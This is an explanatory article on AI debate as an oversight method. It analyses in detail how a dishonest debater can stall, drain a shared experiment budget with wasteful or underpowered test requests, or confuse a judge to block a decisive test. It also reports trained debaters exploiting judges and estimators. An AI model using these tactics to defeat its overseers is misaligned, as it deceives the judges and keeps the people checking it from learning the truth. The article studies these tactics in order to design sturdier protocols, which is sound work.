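# Stalling and cost-shifting under a limited experiment budget in AI debate

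## How experiments enter an AI debate

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot easily answer. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers before a judge, who is either a human or a trusted but weaker AI model. The judge's verdict decides which debater receives the reward, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the judge does not need to already know the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems more capable than the people who oversee them.

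Some questions, though, depend on a fact that nobody can show the judge without measuring something, such as whether a compound kills a certain kind of cell or how a model behaves after a particular training run. The judge then needs an experiment, and experiments cost money and take time. A debater with a weak case may gain by influencing what the judge can still measure within the budget.

### The game and its reward

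In the basic game, both debaters see a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy on its opponent. Irving and colleagues' argument for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim to be tested in each setting.

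The judge checks very little of what might be relevant. In one example from "AI safety via debate", two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The dispute now depends on how fast a passport can be issued, and no longer on the beaches or the weather. A debater who switches to Hawaii at this point loses. The exchange follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree, because either of them would have taken a better branch if there had been one.

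The same narrowing works on a calculation. A debater claims to know how many prime numbers lie below a very large limit and states the count for each half of the range. The opponent points to the half with the error, the debater splits that half again, and the dispute shrinks until the judge only has to test whether a single number is prime. Newer protocols also narrow disputes in steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and the other normally picks one of them to contest. After several such rounds, a human judges only the last sub-claim.

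Debaters learn by self-play, in which copies of the same model debate each other many times and training reinforces whatever won. Each copy therefore faces an opponent of its own strength. But the training signal depends only on the judge's verdict, so if a tactic wins by keeping the judge ignorant, training reinforces it just as it would a good argument.

Below, an honest debater is one that defends the true answer, and a dishonest debater is one that defends a false answer. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Researchers who test debate usually assign the sides instead, because if an honest debater beats every dishonest one, honesty is the best strategy and training should find it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs each debater to defend its assigned statement for three rounds and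 forbids it to concede.

### Claims that no argument can settle

The judge can resolve the passport dispute correctly only if they can find out how long a passport takes. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Anything the debaters reveal must also be impossible to fake.

Their own experiment met both conditions. The "world" was an image of a handwritten digit, which the debaters saw in full. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the debaters uncovered, one per turn. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but could not forge them. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater named their digits in advance and then chose the six pixels between them, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. With four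 pixels, the classifier's accuracy was 48.2% and the honest debater's win rate was 85.2%. Part of the gain came from the advance commitment, since without it the honest debater won 74.4% of the six-pixel games and 59.7% of the four-pixel ones.

Later experiments also suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 paper on weak judges in verifiable domains, reports that in earlier studies debate could beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, when the debaters could quote a text the judge could not see. The advantage was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

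Some questions have no hidden text to quote. Suppose two debaters, Ann and Bob, are debating a new training method. Bob says it at least halves the rate at which a language model cites publications that do not exist, and Ann disagrees. They can argue about the mechanism and the record of similar methods, and a good debate will resolve much of this. But somebody still has to train the model with the method and count how many citations it invents.

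If Ann or Bob ran the experiment and reported the result, the judge would have to take a debater's word for it, and the result could be false. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) are concerned that an AI research agent inside an AI company might sabotage research, for example by producing false results. The judge, or a system that the judge trusts, therefore has to run the experiment.

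### From a test request to the judge's update

A test request is a debater's proposal that the judge or a trusted system run a particular experiment. Debate has no standard procedure for this, but most of the steps follow from the purpose of a request. The debater names the experiment and its cost, and says which result to expect if each answer is correct. The opponent may object that the experiment would not distinguish between the two answers, or that a cheaper one would. If the judge accepts the request, the trusted system runs the experiment, and neither debater touches the equipment or the data. The judge then updates their belief based on the result, and the debate resumes with a smaller remaining budget.

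Bayes' rule gives how far the judge's belief should move. The judge should multiply the earlier odds on Ann's answer by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if Ann is right divided by its probability if Bob is right. Suppose a test points to the true answer nine times in ten, whichever answer that is. A result in Ann's favour then multiplies the odds on her answer by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A judge who started undecided now gives her answer a probability of 90%. A judge who started 70% sure of Bob's answer moves from odds of 3 to 7 on Ann's answer to odds of 27 to 7, a probability of about 79%.

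A result that is equally likely under both answers has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the judge's view, however much the test cost. A debater can request an expensive test that gives the judge almost no information, or an inexpensive one that gives a lot. A decisive test is an experiment within budget whose result would move the judge strongly towards the true answer.

### Kovařík and Carey's model

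*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) is an early paper that gives the fullest formal treatment of experiments in debate. It begins with a set of possible worlds and a probability distribution from which the actual world, w, is drawn. It then adds questions, answers, a measure of how far an answer lies from the truth, and a set of experiments that the judge can perform. An experiment e assigns a set of worlds to each possible world, and a judge who performs it learns that the actual world belongs to e(w), the set assigned to w. In the citation dispute, training the model and counting would rule out every world in which the count would be different.

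In this formalism, a result can be incomplete but never false, so it can represent a test that misleads one time in ten only if the description of the world includes the random factors in each run.

The debaters see the world, give their answers and argue until the dialogue ends. A rule that the designer fixed in advance then selects one experiment based on the dialogue. The result and the dialogue together determine each debater's reward, a number between −1 and +1. Each debate therefore has exactly one experiment, which comes after the last argument and has no price. Kovařík and Carey describe experiments as a cheaper and possibly less reliable way to get information, but the payoffs don't include any cost. They also mention an extension with "dangerous experiments", which sometimes impose payoffs directly instead of giving information. This models an accident rather than a price, since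 a price would be charged for every experiment and the judge would still get the information.

"(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?" proves its results in a simplified model called feature debate. The world is an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, and each argument reveals one of them. The judge reasons perfectly but has the "patience" for only 2N arguments, N from each side, and can check one feature by experiment. The analysis leaves out lies about features, on the grounds that the opponent would point out a lie and the judge would test it and punish the liar. The threat of the experiment is enough to deter lying, so the judge never has to run it, and the scarce resource is the judge's patience.

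Under that limit, debate finds the truth if the answer depends on N features or fewer, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, debate can fail completely. Suppose a statement is true only if N + 1 features all equal 1, which they do, and the judge's prior for each feature is uniform between 0 and 1. The judge considers the statement practically impossible until the last feature is revealed. The honest debater can reveal only N of them, and the dishonest one talks about something else, so the error is 1, the largest possible. If the question is instead whether an odd or even number of N + 1 coin flips came up heads, the judge stays at 50% until the last coin is revealed. Both debaters do best by answering "one half", and the expected error is ½.

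Kovařík and Carey also construct a case of stalling. The dishonest debater reveals an improbable defect that makes the true answer look false, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal an equally improbable remedy. In a stronger version, the remedy has k parts, so one move by the dishonest debater uses up k of the honest debater's turns. If Ann, the honest debater, has five turns and needs three for her case, a single defect with a three-part remedy leaves her one turn short.

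On other questions, a judge who hears only a few arguments can do better. When the pieces of evidence are independent given the answer, their weights add up in log-odds, and the judge's final position is the prior plus the N strongest arguments on one side minus the N strongest on the other. If each debater leads with its strongest argument, the judge can often tell early that the side that is behind can't catch up. When each feature counts for at most half as much as the one before it, a debate in which every argument reveals one bit has an error of at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L is a bound on how much the answer can vary between worlds. With L = 1 and 16 arguments a side, the error is at most 1/16.

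Two of the model's assumptions may not hold in a dispute like the one about citations. The first is that the debaters know the whole world, whereas in practice nobody may yet know how a training run will turn out. The paper lists imperfect information as an extension. The second is that each debater has N turns of its own, so a dishonest debater can waste its opponent's turns only by saying something that needs a reply. If both sides draw on the same fund for experiments, one debater can spend the shared money directly.

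### What counts towards the budget

The experiment budget, B, is the maximum total cost of the experiments that the judge can run in one debate, where experiment e costs c(e). Fitting this into Kovařík and Carey's model would require letting results arrive during the dialogue and giving each one a cost.

A test uses resources that the judge's side must supply: money for materials or participants, compute for training runs, time on laboratory equipment, and the judge's attention. Somebody has to understand the proposal and read the result, and a test that is cheap to run can produce a log that takes days to interpret. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes human time as typically one of the most expensive resources and measures oversight by the number of bits that the judge must inspect. The debaters' own reasoning does not count toward what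 a test uses, since it takes nothing from the fund for tests.

Adding all this up in one unit is a simplification, because a judge can't exchange an hour of attention for an hour on a computing cluster. A real judge might run out of one and still have plenty of the other.

The experiment budget is likely to be tightest during training, when the same model goes through many debates. A company might pay for one large experiment before an important decision but be unable to pay for ten thousand of them. Irving and colleagues suggest reducing the need for human judgement by training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. Such a model might predict the result of an experiment, but observing the result would still require running the experiment.

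The closest thing to an experiment budget in the original proposal is the pixel limit in a game for human players. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel during the whole game. The limit matters little, because if Ann says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he effectively concedes that she is right. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they had played it only informally. Lying is hard partly because one pixel is enough to expose a lie and neither player can use up the other's.

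### What published protocols limit instead

No published debate protocol appears to count experiments against a limited budget held by the judge. Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found none, but they did not cover forum posts, where some of the earlier work on debate appeared, so an informal proposal may exist.

Much of the experimental work needs no such budget, because no new evidence can enter the debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two language models accuse different suspects in a detective story over six turns and may not introduce outside evidence. In another common design, the judge cannot read the text that contains the facts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes early experiments of this kind, in which the judge saw only short quotations that the system had verified. The human debaters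 in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) quoted evidence in a similar way. Each quotation is a small test with a certain result and requires no laboratory work.

In *Tool-MAD* (2026), one debater searches a fixed collection of documents for evidence and the other searches the live web. If they don't agree within a maximum number of rounds, a judge decides. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a monetary cost, which is the price of the text that the models read and write while they debate.

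The theoretical work comes closer, because it counts how often the judge consults an outside source. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) calls this source an oracle. There it stands mainly for human judgement, but it can also include search results, camera or sensor readings and the output of other software, so a laboratory result would fit. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version in which the oracle's answers are random and the judge uses it to settle the one claim in dispute. The main results of this line of work are bounds on the number of queries, but these bounds treat every query alike, even though a sensor reading costs much less than a training run.

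Buhl and colleagues write about questions that need experiments. Their research agent works on problems in AI development that would take people 5 to 15 days, explicitly excluding the compute time for experiments. The agent runs in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, 12 hours in their example, and may use the machines there as it likes. This design limits the compute available for the agent's research, but that limit is not part of the debate's rules.

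The closest match to a test request comes from cognitive science. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026), AI agents represent rival theories of the mind. Each cycle starts from the points where the theories' predictions diverge. The agents propose experiments, and the system registers the predictions, then uses the outcomes to update its degree of belief in each theory. A debate would need almost the same sequence. But the agents may revise parts of their theories as they go, and in the simulation study the outcomes came from a known cognitive model, so an extra experiment needed no participants or laboratory.

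### Ann and Bob with a budget of 100

Because there is nothing published to analyse, the citation dispute uses illustrative numbers. Every result derived from them, here and in later sections, is this reference's own calculation.

Ann and Bob disagree about whether the method halves the rate of invented citations. Ann, who is honest, says it does not, and Bob, who is dishonest, says it does. Both know who is right, but the judge starts undecided. The judge has a budget of 100 units for experiments, and both debaters may request experiments from it. The decisive test is to train two copies of the model, one with the method and one without, ask both the same questions and look up every citation in a library catalogue. This test uses 60 units and gives the correct answer 90% of the time. A debater scores +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Bob makes the first request.

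If the judge runs the decisive test and follows the result, Ann wins nine times in ten. Her expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, and Bob's is −0.8. Arguing about the result cannot help Bob, because the judge in the example follows it, so he can do better only if the test is never run.

Bob can block the decisive test without discrediting it or finding another that favours his side. The judge needs at least 60 units for the decisive test. A request that costs 40 leaves exactly enough, but one that costs 41 leaves only 59. Bob's test can measure anything, and under these rules he pays nothing for it. The judge could refuse, but does not know which debater is lying, and spending 41 units on, say, an audit of how the model formats its references may look like sensible preparation.

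Bob's advantage depends largely on going first. If Ann had the first request, she would ask for the decisive test at once, and Bob could do her little harm with the remaining 40 units. The common fund here favors whoever spends first, unlike Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, which favor whoever speaks last. Tossing a coin for the order, as they do, would protect Ann in half the debates. Giving each debater a separate allowance, as in the one-pixel game, would stop Bob from spending Ann's share but leave her with 50 units, ten fewer than the test requires. How much Bob gains by emptying the fund depends on the default verdict, which is the outcome the rules prescribe if the fund runs out before the question is settled.

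## What the judge decides when the budget runs out

Some default verdicts would give Bob a reason to stall.

### Stalling, expensive requests and confusion

Stalling means requesting tests or prolonging the debate to prevent a decisive test rather than to inform the judge. The judge can't see a debater's purpose, but we can make the definition more exact by supposing that the judge had unlimited money. Ann would still want the 60-unit test, because she expects the result to favour her. Bob's audit of reference formatting would no longer help him, because the judge could pay for it and still run the decisive test.

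An honest request can also be expensive. If the cheapest useful test cost 95 units, asking for it would still be a proper use of the budget, even though Ann would leave almost nothing for anyone else. A test can also be informative and still be a stall. Suppose Bob spends his 41 units on a test that points to the right answer 60% of the time. If the judge follows the result, Bob's expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. He would never ask for this test if the budget were unlimited, but here it replaces a test that would lose him 0.8.

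In the stalling case that Kovařík and Carey construct, the judge "runs out of patience" and goes with a first impression that may be wrong. Stalling works by keeping the judge from getting the evidence. A debater can also use a separate tactic, confusing the judge into misreading evidence that is already available, which works however large the budget is.

### Forced draws in the early work on debate

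The original debate proposal addressed delay, but only in arguments. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters who settle a question about a board game by playing it for at most 100 moves. The losing player may be able to delay defeat past move 100. The paper's remedy is to let a debater claim that the game will take too long. The opponent tests this claim by trying to win quickly, and a win within 100 moves proves that the debate could have decided the question. The judge should reward an admission of ignorance only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified.

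In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), a report on work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues warn that a dishonest debater might delay the debate, create confusion or find some other way to force a draw. The passage is a few sentences long, does not mention experiments and offers no remedy. The researchers planned to look for such strategies and remove them one at a time.

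The team had seen plenty of evasion when people debated physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early free-text debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or claimed that they were too vague to answer. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent stalled by asking what that meant and adding a new question.

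Barnes and colleagues don't count how often debaters used these tactics, and their debaters wasted text and attention rather than experiments. The team also avoided questions that rested only on observation. They had trouble with one about slinkies because they had videos of the behaviour but no good explanation for it. We can therefore learn little from their debates about disputes like Ann and Bob's, which depend on an observation.

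Barnes and colleagues tried to prevent evasion with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the current argument. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team used a backtracking rule instead. If a debater gets an unexpected answer, the debate goes back to the round in question, the opponent commits to an answer, and the two replay the debate from there. The team admits that a debater who expects to lose could backtrack forever, and relies on good faith to prevent this. They accept this for human stand-ins because they think cross-examination would give AI systems the right incentives without depending on good faith. With an experiment budget, the AI debaters themselves would request the experiments, so good faith would not be a safe assumption.

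The team also proposed a version with two players on each side. One player challenges an opponent's answer, and the player's partner then guesses which of two answers came from the uninformed opponent. A correct guess wins the debate. A reader commented that a blind guess is right half the time, so a side should challenge as soon as its chance of convincing the judge falls below 50%. A debater deciding whether to stall makes the same kind of comparison.

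### The condition for stalling to pay

Let T be the dishonest debater's expected reward if the judge runs the decisive test, and D the reward under the default verdict. If stalling carries no penalty, the debater benefits from it whenever D is greater than T, and gains D − T. A test that is right with probability p gives T = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. For Bob, T is −0.8. If the default is a draw, D is 0 and stalling gains him 0.8.

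The judge may refuse some of Bob's requests. If a stall succeeds with probability s, and a failed attempt leaves the decisive test affordable, his expected gain from trying is s(D − T). Even if the judge turns down three wasteful requests out of four, Bob's expected gain is still 0.2, so he should try. Bob has more reason to stall when the test is more accurate. If the judge declares a draw when the budget runs out, the gain from blocking the test is 0.2 when the test is right 60% of the time and 0.98 when it is right 99% of the time.

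Giving the dishonest debater −0.8 or less whenever the budget runs out would remove the incentive, but the judge doesn't know which debater is dishonest. So the default can depend only on what the judge can observe, such as who made the claim, who spent the money and which answer seems more likely. The table gives this reference's own calculations for five defaults.

| Default verdict | Bob's reward if the budget runs out | Bob's gain from stalling |
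|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0 | 0.8 |
| Judge's best guess, with the judge undecided | 0 | 0.8 |
| Claimant loses, and Bob made the claim | −1 | −0.2 |
| Claimant loses, and Ann made the claim | +1 | 1.8 |
| Bigger spender loses, and Bob spent more | −1 | −0.2 |
| Bigger spender loses, and Ann spent more | +1 | 1.8 |
| Debate discarded | None | Depends on the training method |

### A draw or the judge's best guess

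A debater who expects to lose benefits from a draw. If the debaters choose their own answers, a debater who can always force a draw risks nothing by giving a false one. Kovařík and Carey's model breaks ties at random. This gives Bob the same expected reward, but the designer then adopts a false answer half the time instead of recording that the question is open.

Irving and colleagues' remedy would help here, because a debater who wanted a draw would have to argue that no test within the budget could have settled the question. Ann could reply by naming the 60-unit test. The judge would have to consider the original 100 units, because once Bob has spent 41, no test within the remaining 59 can settle the question. Irving and colleagues also warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything. A designer would notice if debaters always pleaded ignorance,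 but might not notice that a particular plea was unjustified.

Under the best-guess rule, the judge picks the more likely answer without the test. If that guess is right with probability g, Bob's default reward is 1 − 2g and his gain from stalling is 2(p − g), which is positive whenever the test is more accurate than the guess. The human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* were right in 84% of debates. If Ann and Bob's judge did as well on argument alone, Bob would gain only 0.12 by stalling. But those human judges could read verified quotations from the hidden text, so 84% is probably too high an estimate for a judge who has seen no evidence.

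Bob can also use the rest of the debate to influence the judge's guess. If he lowers the judge's accuracy to 30%, his gain rises to 1.2. In 29% of the debates that the human judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests rhetorical strategies aimed at such weaknesses. It uses only debates in which the rhetoric had already moved an AI judge towards the intended side, so it can't show how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

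A judge might treat the wasteful request as evidence. If dishonest debaters ask for 41-unit audits twice as often as honest ones, an undecided judge who sees Bob ask for one should consider Ann's answer twice as likely to be correct as Bob's, and Bob loses. But once Bob learns this, he stops asking, and the remaining requests come mostly from honest debaters. The judge then has no reason to penalize a request, and Bob can start again. To keep deterring him, the judge would have to commit to a penalty in advance.

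### A loss for one side

A burden of proof is a commitment of this kind, because the side making the claim loses if the question stays open. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, has a similar rule for mathematics. In one of its protocols, the judge must mark a solution incorrect if the debater who wrote it, Alice, relies on an advanced result without proving it. Alice can always avoid this by writing out the proof. In a dispute about the world, however, the claimant needs an experiment, and the opponent may have already spent the budget for it.

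In the running example, Bob claims that the training method works. If he empties the fund, he gets −1, which is worse than the −0.8 he expects from the test, so he has no reason to stall. But Ann now has a reason to stall, because the default gives her +1 and she expects only +0.8 from the test. If she did, the judge would reach the right verdict without learning anything about the method.

Now suppose the method does work. Ann says it does, and Bob denies it. If Bob empties the fund, he wins outright and his gain is 1.8, more than twice what he would get from a draw. Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair when one side has more to prove than the other.

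Putting the burden on the critic creates the opposite problem. Barnes and colleagues' rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, and they found that a dishonest debater could exploit this by making an argument too large for either side to check. The wording of the question can also decide who the claimant is. The burden moves to the other side if "the method halves the rate of invented citations" is reworded as "the method leaves more than half of them in place." A designer may still want a burden of proof where one kind of mistake is much worse, such as approving an unsafe system, but would have to choose the wording before the debate starts.

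Making the bigger spender lose defeats Bob's original plan, because he has spent 41 units and Ann nothing, so he would get −1. But honest debaters often need to spend more, because they want the evidence. Suppose the decisive test has two stages: training the two copies, which takes 45 units, and looking up their citations, which takes 15. Bob passes on his first turn, and Ann requests the training. Bob then requests his 41-unit audit, which leaves 14 units, one too few for the second stage. Ann has spent 45 and Bob 41, so she loses and Bob gains 1.8 by stalling. If Ann expects this, she may request nothing.

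### Discarding the debate

The judge could instead throw the debate away. Kovařík and Carey mention ignoring "suspicious or uninformative debates" as a possible extension, but don't analyse it. The effect on Bob depends on how training treats the missing result. Reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse. If a discarded debate counts as 0, stalling scores 0.8 more than facing the test, the same as with a draw. If the designer also leaves discarded debates out of the average, training neither rewards nor penalises stalling.

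The judge has still spent part of the budget on Bob's audit. If Bob stalls in three debates out of four, the judge has to start four debates on average to get one that ends with a test. The remaining debates are also a biased sample. Bob has to use up 81 units to block a decisive test that needs 20, and more to block a smaller one, so questions with smaller tests are more likely to remain. Accuracy on those questions could make the method look better than it is.

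Fining both debaters for an inconclusive debate would discourage Bob if the fine were more than 0.8, but the game would no longer be zero-sum. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters who both lose from an inconclusive debate have a reason to cooperate at the expense of accuracy. For example, Ann might not challenge one of Bob's smaller lies if he agrees not to drain the fund.

### Anthropic's 2023 design

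Researchers at Anthropic and New York University worked on a form of debate that deliberately allows an undecided outcome if neither debater makes a complete case. In the design that *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes, two debaters argue over two possible answers in one continuous transcript. The judge considers the whole argument instead of narrowing it to a single point, and trains on questions with known answers.

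In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same project, Bowman (2023) explains that a judge may think one debater argued much better and still report 50–50, because that debater has not shown that its answer must be right. Bowman is content for many debates to remain undecided as long as the judge is right about the ones it decides.

The debaters' rewards depend on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% sure of one answer, its defender gets a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one. At 50–50, Bob gets a draw. If the reward is the difference between the two probabilities, and the decisive test leaves the judge 90% sure of one answer or the other, Bob's expected reward is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.64. Stalling now gains him 0.64, somewhat less than before. Anthropic's experiments instead used the difference between the judge model's logits,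 which equals the log-odds. On that scale, Bob's expected reward is about −1.8 from this test and about −4.5 from one that is right 99% of the time. The scale has no upper limit, so the gain from blocking a test keeps growing as the test improves.

The designers acknowledge that if the judge evaluates the whole argument, some questions will take extremely large amounts of resources to resolve and others may be impossible. Bowman expects that a successful case will often be close to a proof, and that debates may become very long. With a fixed budget, a question can go unresolved even if nobody stalls. If Ann and Bob's judge starts undecided and needs 95% confidence for a verdict, one decisive test is not enough. Two independent runs that agree would give odds of 81 to 1, or nearly 99%, but they would use 120 units of budget and the judge has only 100. A stricter standard protects the judge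 from false verdicts but also makes it easier for Bob to prevent a true one.

In the same project's human debates, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges lost 0.05 points for every extra round. Debaters had no such penalty, because the researchers didn't want to encourage those who expected to lose to argue badly just to end the debate. A dishonest debater could therefore prolong the debate while only the judge lost points. The researchers hoped that a stalemate would at least leave the judge uncertain instead of wrong. But judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time, and in a quarter of the wrong verdicts the judge had stopped after a single round.

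Anthropic's training experiment gave the debaters little chance to stall, because each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. The judge, a version of Claude 2, then picked one of the two answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) does not count this as a significant gain and presents its own result as the first significant one.

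Later training results are mixed. Google DeepMind's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when a single model trained directly on an AI judge's reward for mathematics, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training through debate reduced this problem. *When Debate Fails* reports a worse outcome for a protocol in which one model makes an argument and another estimates how likely its claims are to be true. Although the researchers had carefully matched the rewards to the theory, the trained models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. This suggests that training can make debate uninformative without anyone intending it, though it was not stalling in the sense used here because the protocol had no experiment budget. It is unclear whether anyone has trained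 debaters under a rule that lets them benefit from an undecided verdict.

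## Costly, numerous and inconclusive test requests

Bob's 41-unit audit is the smallest request that blocks the decisive test, but a judge might refuse it. He has better options. Suppose he is ready to spend 45 units, which would leave 55, five fewer than the decisive test needs. He could use the 45 units for one large test of a side issue, nine small tests, or a weak version of the decisive test.

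### An expensive test of a side issue

Bob asks for a 45-unit audit of how the model formats its references, arguing that formatting errors could distort the decisive test, which looks up every citation in a library catalogue. If the model misspells an author's name or shortens a title, the search may miss a real publication, and the judge would count it as invented. Researchers often check a measuring method before they rely on it, so a careful judge may hesitate to refuse.

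Ann can propose a cheaper check, in which a person searches again by hand for the citations that the catalogue search missed. She can also ask Bob which result of the audit would count against his answer. If he can't name one, every result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the audit can't change the judge's belief by itself.

Bob may reply that he wanted the audit only to make the later test more reliable, not to settle the dispute. That is sometimes a good reason for a test, but the judge has to be able to pay for both. Even if the audit raised the accuracy of the decisive test from 90% to 95%, the two together would cost 105 units and the judge has 100, so paying for the audit would leave too little to run the test it was meant to improve.

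Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with arguments, the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a debater can efficiently produce a dishonest argument that the opponent can't efficiently refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) says that when a debate splits a question into smaller ones, a dishonest debater can break an easy problem into difficult or even intractable parts. Ann's task is somewhat easier than refuting such an argument, because she doesn't have to find out how the model formats its references. She only has to convince the judge that the answer doesn't matter.

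### Nine small tests

Bob could instead ask for a 5-unit test, which trains a very small model with and without the method and looks up the citations each version gives on medical questions. He could then ask for the same test on law, history and other subjects until he has covered nine. Each request uses a twentieth of the original budget, and checking several subjects seems more thorough than checking one.

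After eight of these tests, the judge still has 60 units, enough for the decisive test. The ninth leaves 55, which is too few. A judge who considers each request separately sees another 5-unit test every time, and by the ninth has already approved eight like it. Ann's best reply is to ask the judge at the start to treat the series as one 45-unit request and compare it with the decisive test.

The comparison depends on how accurate the small tests are. If each one points to the true answer 55% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority of nine is right 62% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time, which matches the decisive test while using 15 fewer units of the budget. Many small tests can therefore be a good use of the budget, so the judge can't treat the number of requests as proof of stalling.

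Ann may have a good objection to assuming that the tests are independent. All nine use very small models, and the method might work on small models but fail on the large one that the debate is about. In that case, the nine results would tend to be wrong together. If all nine always agreed, the series would be no more accurate than a single test.

A long series of tests also gives Bob results he can cite. With nine independent tests that are each right 55% of the time, about four on average will favour his false answer, and the chance that none will is 0.5%. He can then argue at length about the subjects where the method seemed to work. Ann should ask the judge to decide in advance how to combine the nine results.

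### A test with too little power

The hardest request to refuse may be a smaller version of the decisive test. Bob proposes to use 45 units, a quarter fewer than the full test, to train the two copies for a shorter time and look up fewer citations. This version has the same design and measures exactly what the debaters disagree about, but it points to the true answer only 55% of the time.

The problem with this test is its low statistical power. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture on statistical testing, distinguishes two kinds of error. A type I error is a false positive, such as finding that the method works when it doesn't. A type II error is a false negative, such as missing a real improvement. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect and so avoids a type II error. Checking more citations usually raises the power. With a fixed number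 of citations, the judge can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Unlike power, which is a property of the test before anyone runs it, a likelihood ratio belongs to a particular result. If the weak test makes both kinds of error 45% of the time, either result has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A result this weak moves an undecided judge to only 55% confidence, compared with 90% for the decisive test.

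A weak test can also be more informative when it comes out one way than the other. Suppose a test has a 5% false positive rate, the limit researchers commonly use, but a power of only 15%. It is right 95% of the time if the method doesn't work and 15% of the time if it does, which again averages 55%. A positive result is three times as likely if the method works, so it would make an undecided judge 75% sure that it does. A negative result is almost equally likely whether or not the method works, so it should leave the judge only 53% sure that it doesn't.

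Now suppose the method works and Bob denies it. The lopsided test will find no significant difference 85% of the time, and Bob can present this as evidence that the method is useless. A judge who thinks a non-significant result shows there is no effect will give him the win. Ann can prevent this by asking for the test's power before the judge spends any of the budget on it. In the original dispute, she can also point out that 15 more units would raise the chance of a right answer from 55% to 90%.

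### How many weak tests would match the decisive one?

Repeating the weak test, as Bob might suggest, doesn't make the judge more accurate. The budget allows two runs, for 90 units, but if the results disagree, the judge has to guess. Counting those guesses, the judge is right 55% of the time after two runs, the same as after one.

The mathematics of repeated tests grew out of a similar complaint about waste. As QuantEcon recounts, the US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs during the Second World War. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, at perhaps 1,000. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was clearly better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, statistical analysts working for the government, passed the problem to Abraham Wald. Wald published his solution in *Sequential Tests of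 Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

In Wald's sequential test, the judge adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios as the results arrive. Results that favor Ann raise the total, and results that favor Bob lower it. The judge stops as soon as the total reaches an upper or lower limit. For the verdict to be correct 90% of the time, whether Ann or Bob is right, the limits are ln 9 and −ln 9, about ±2.197.

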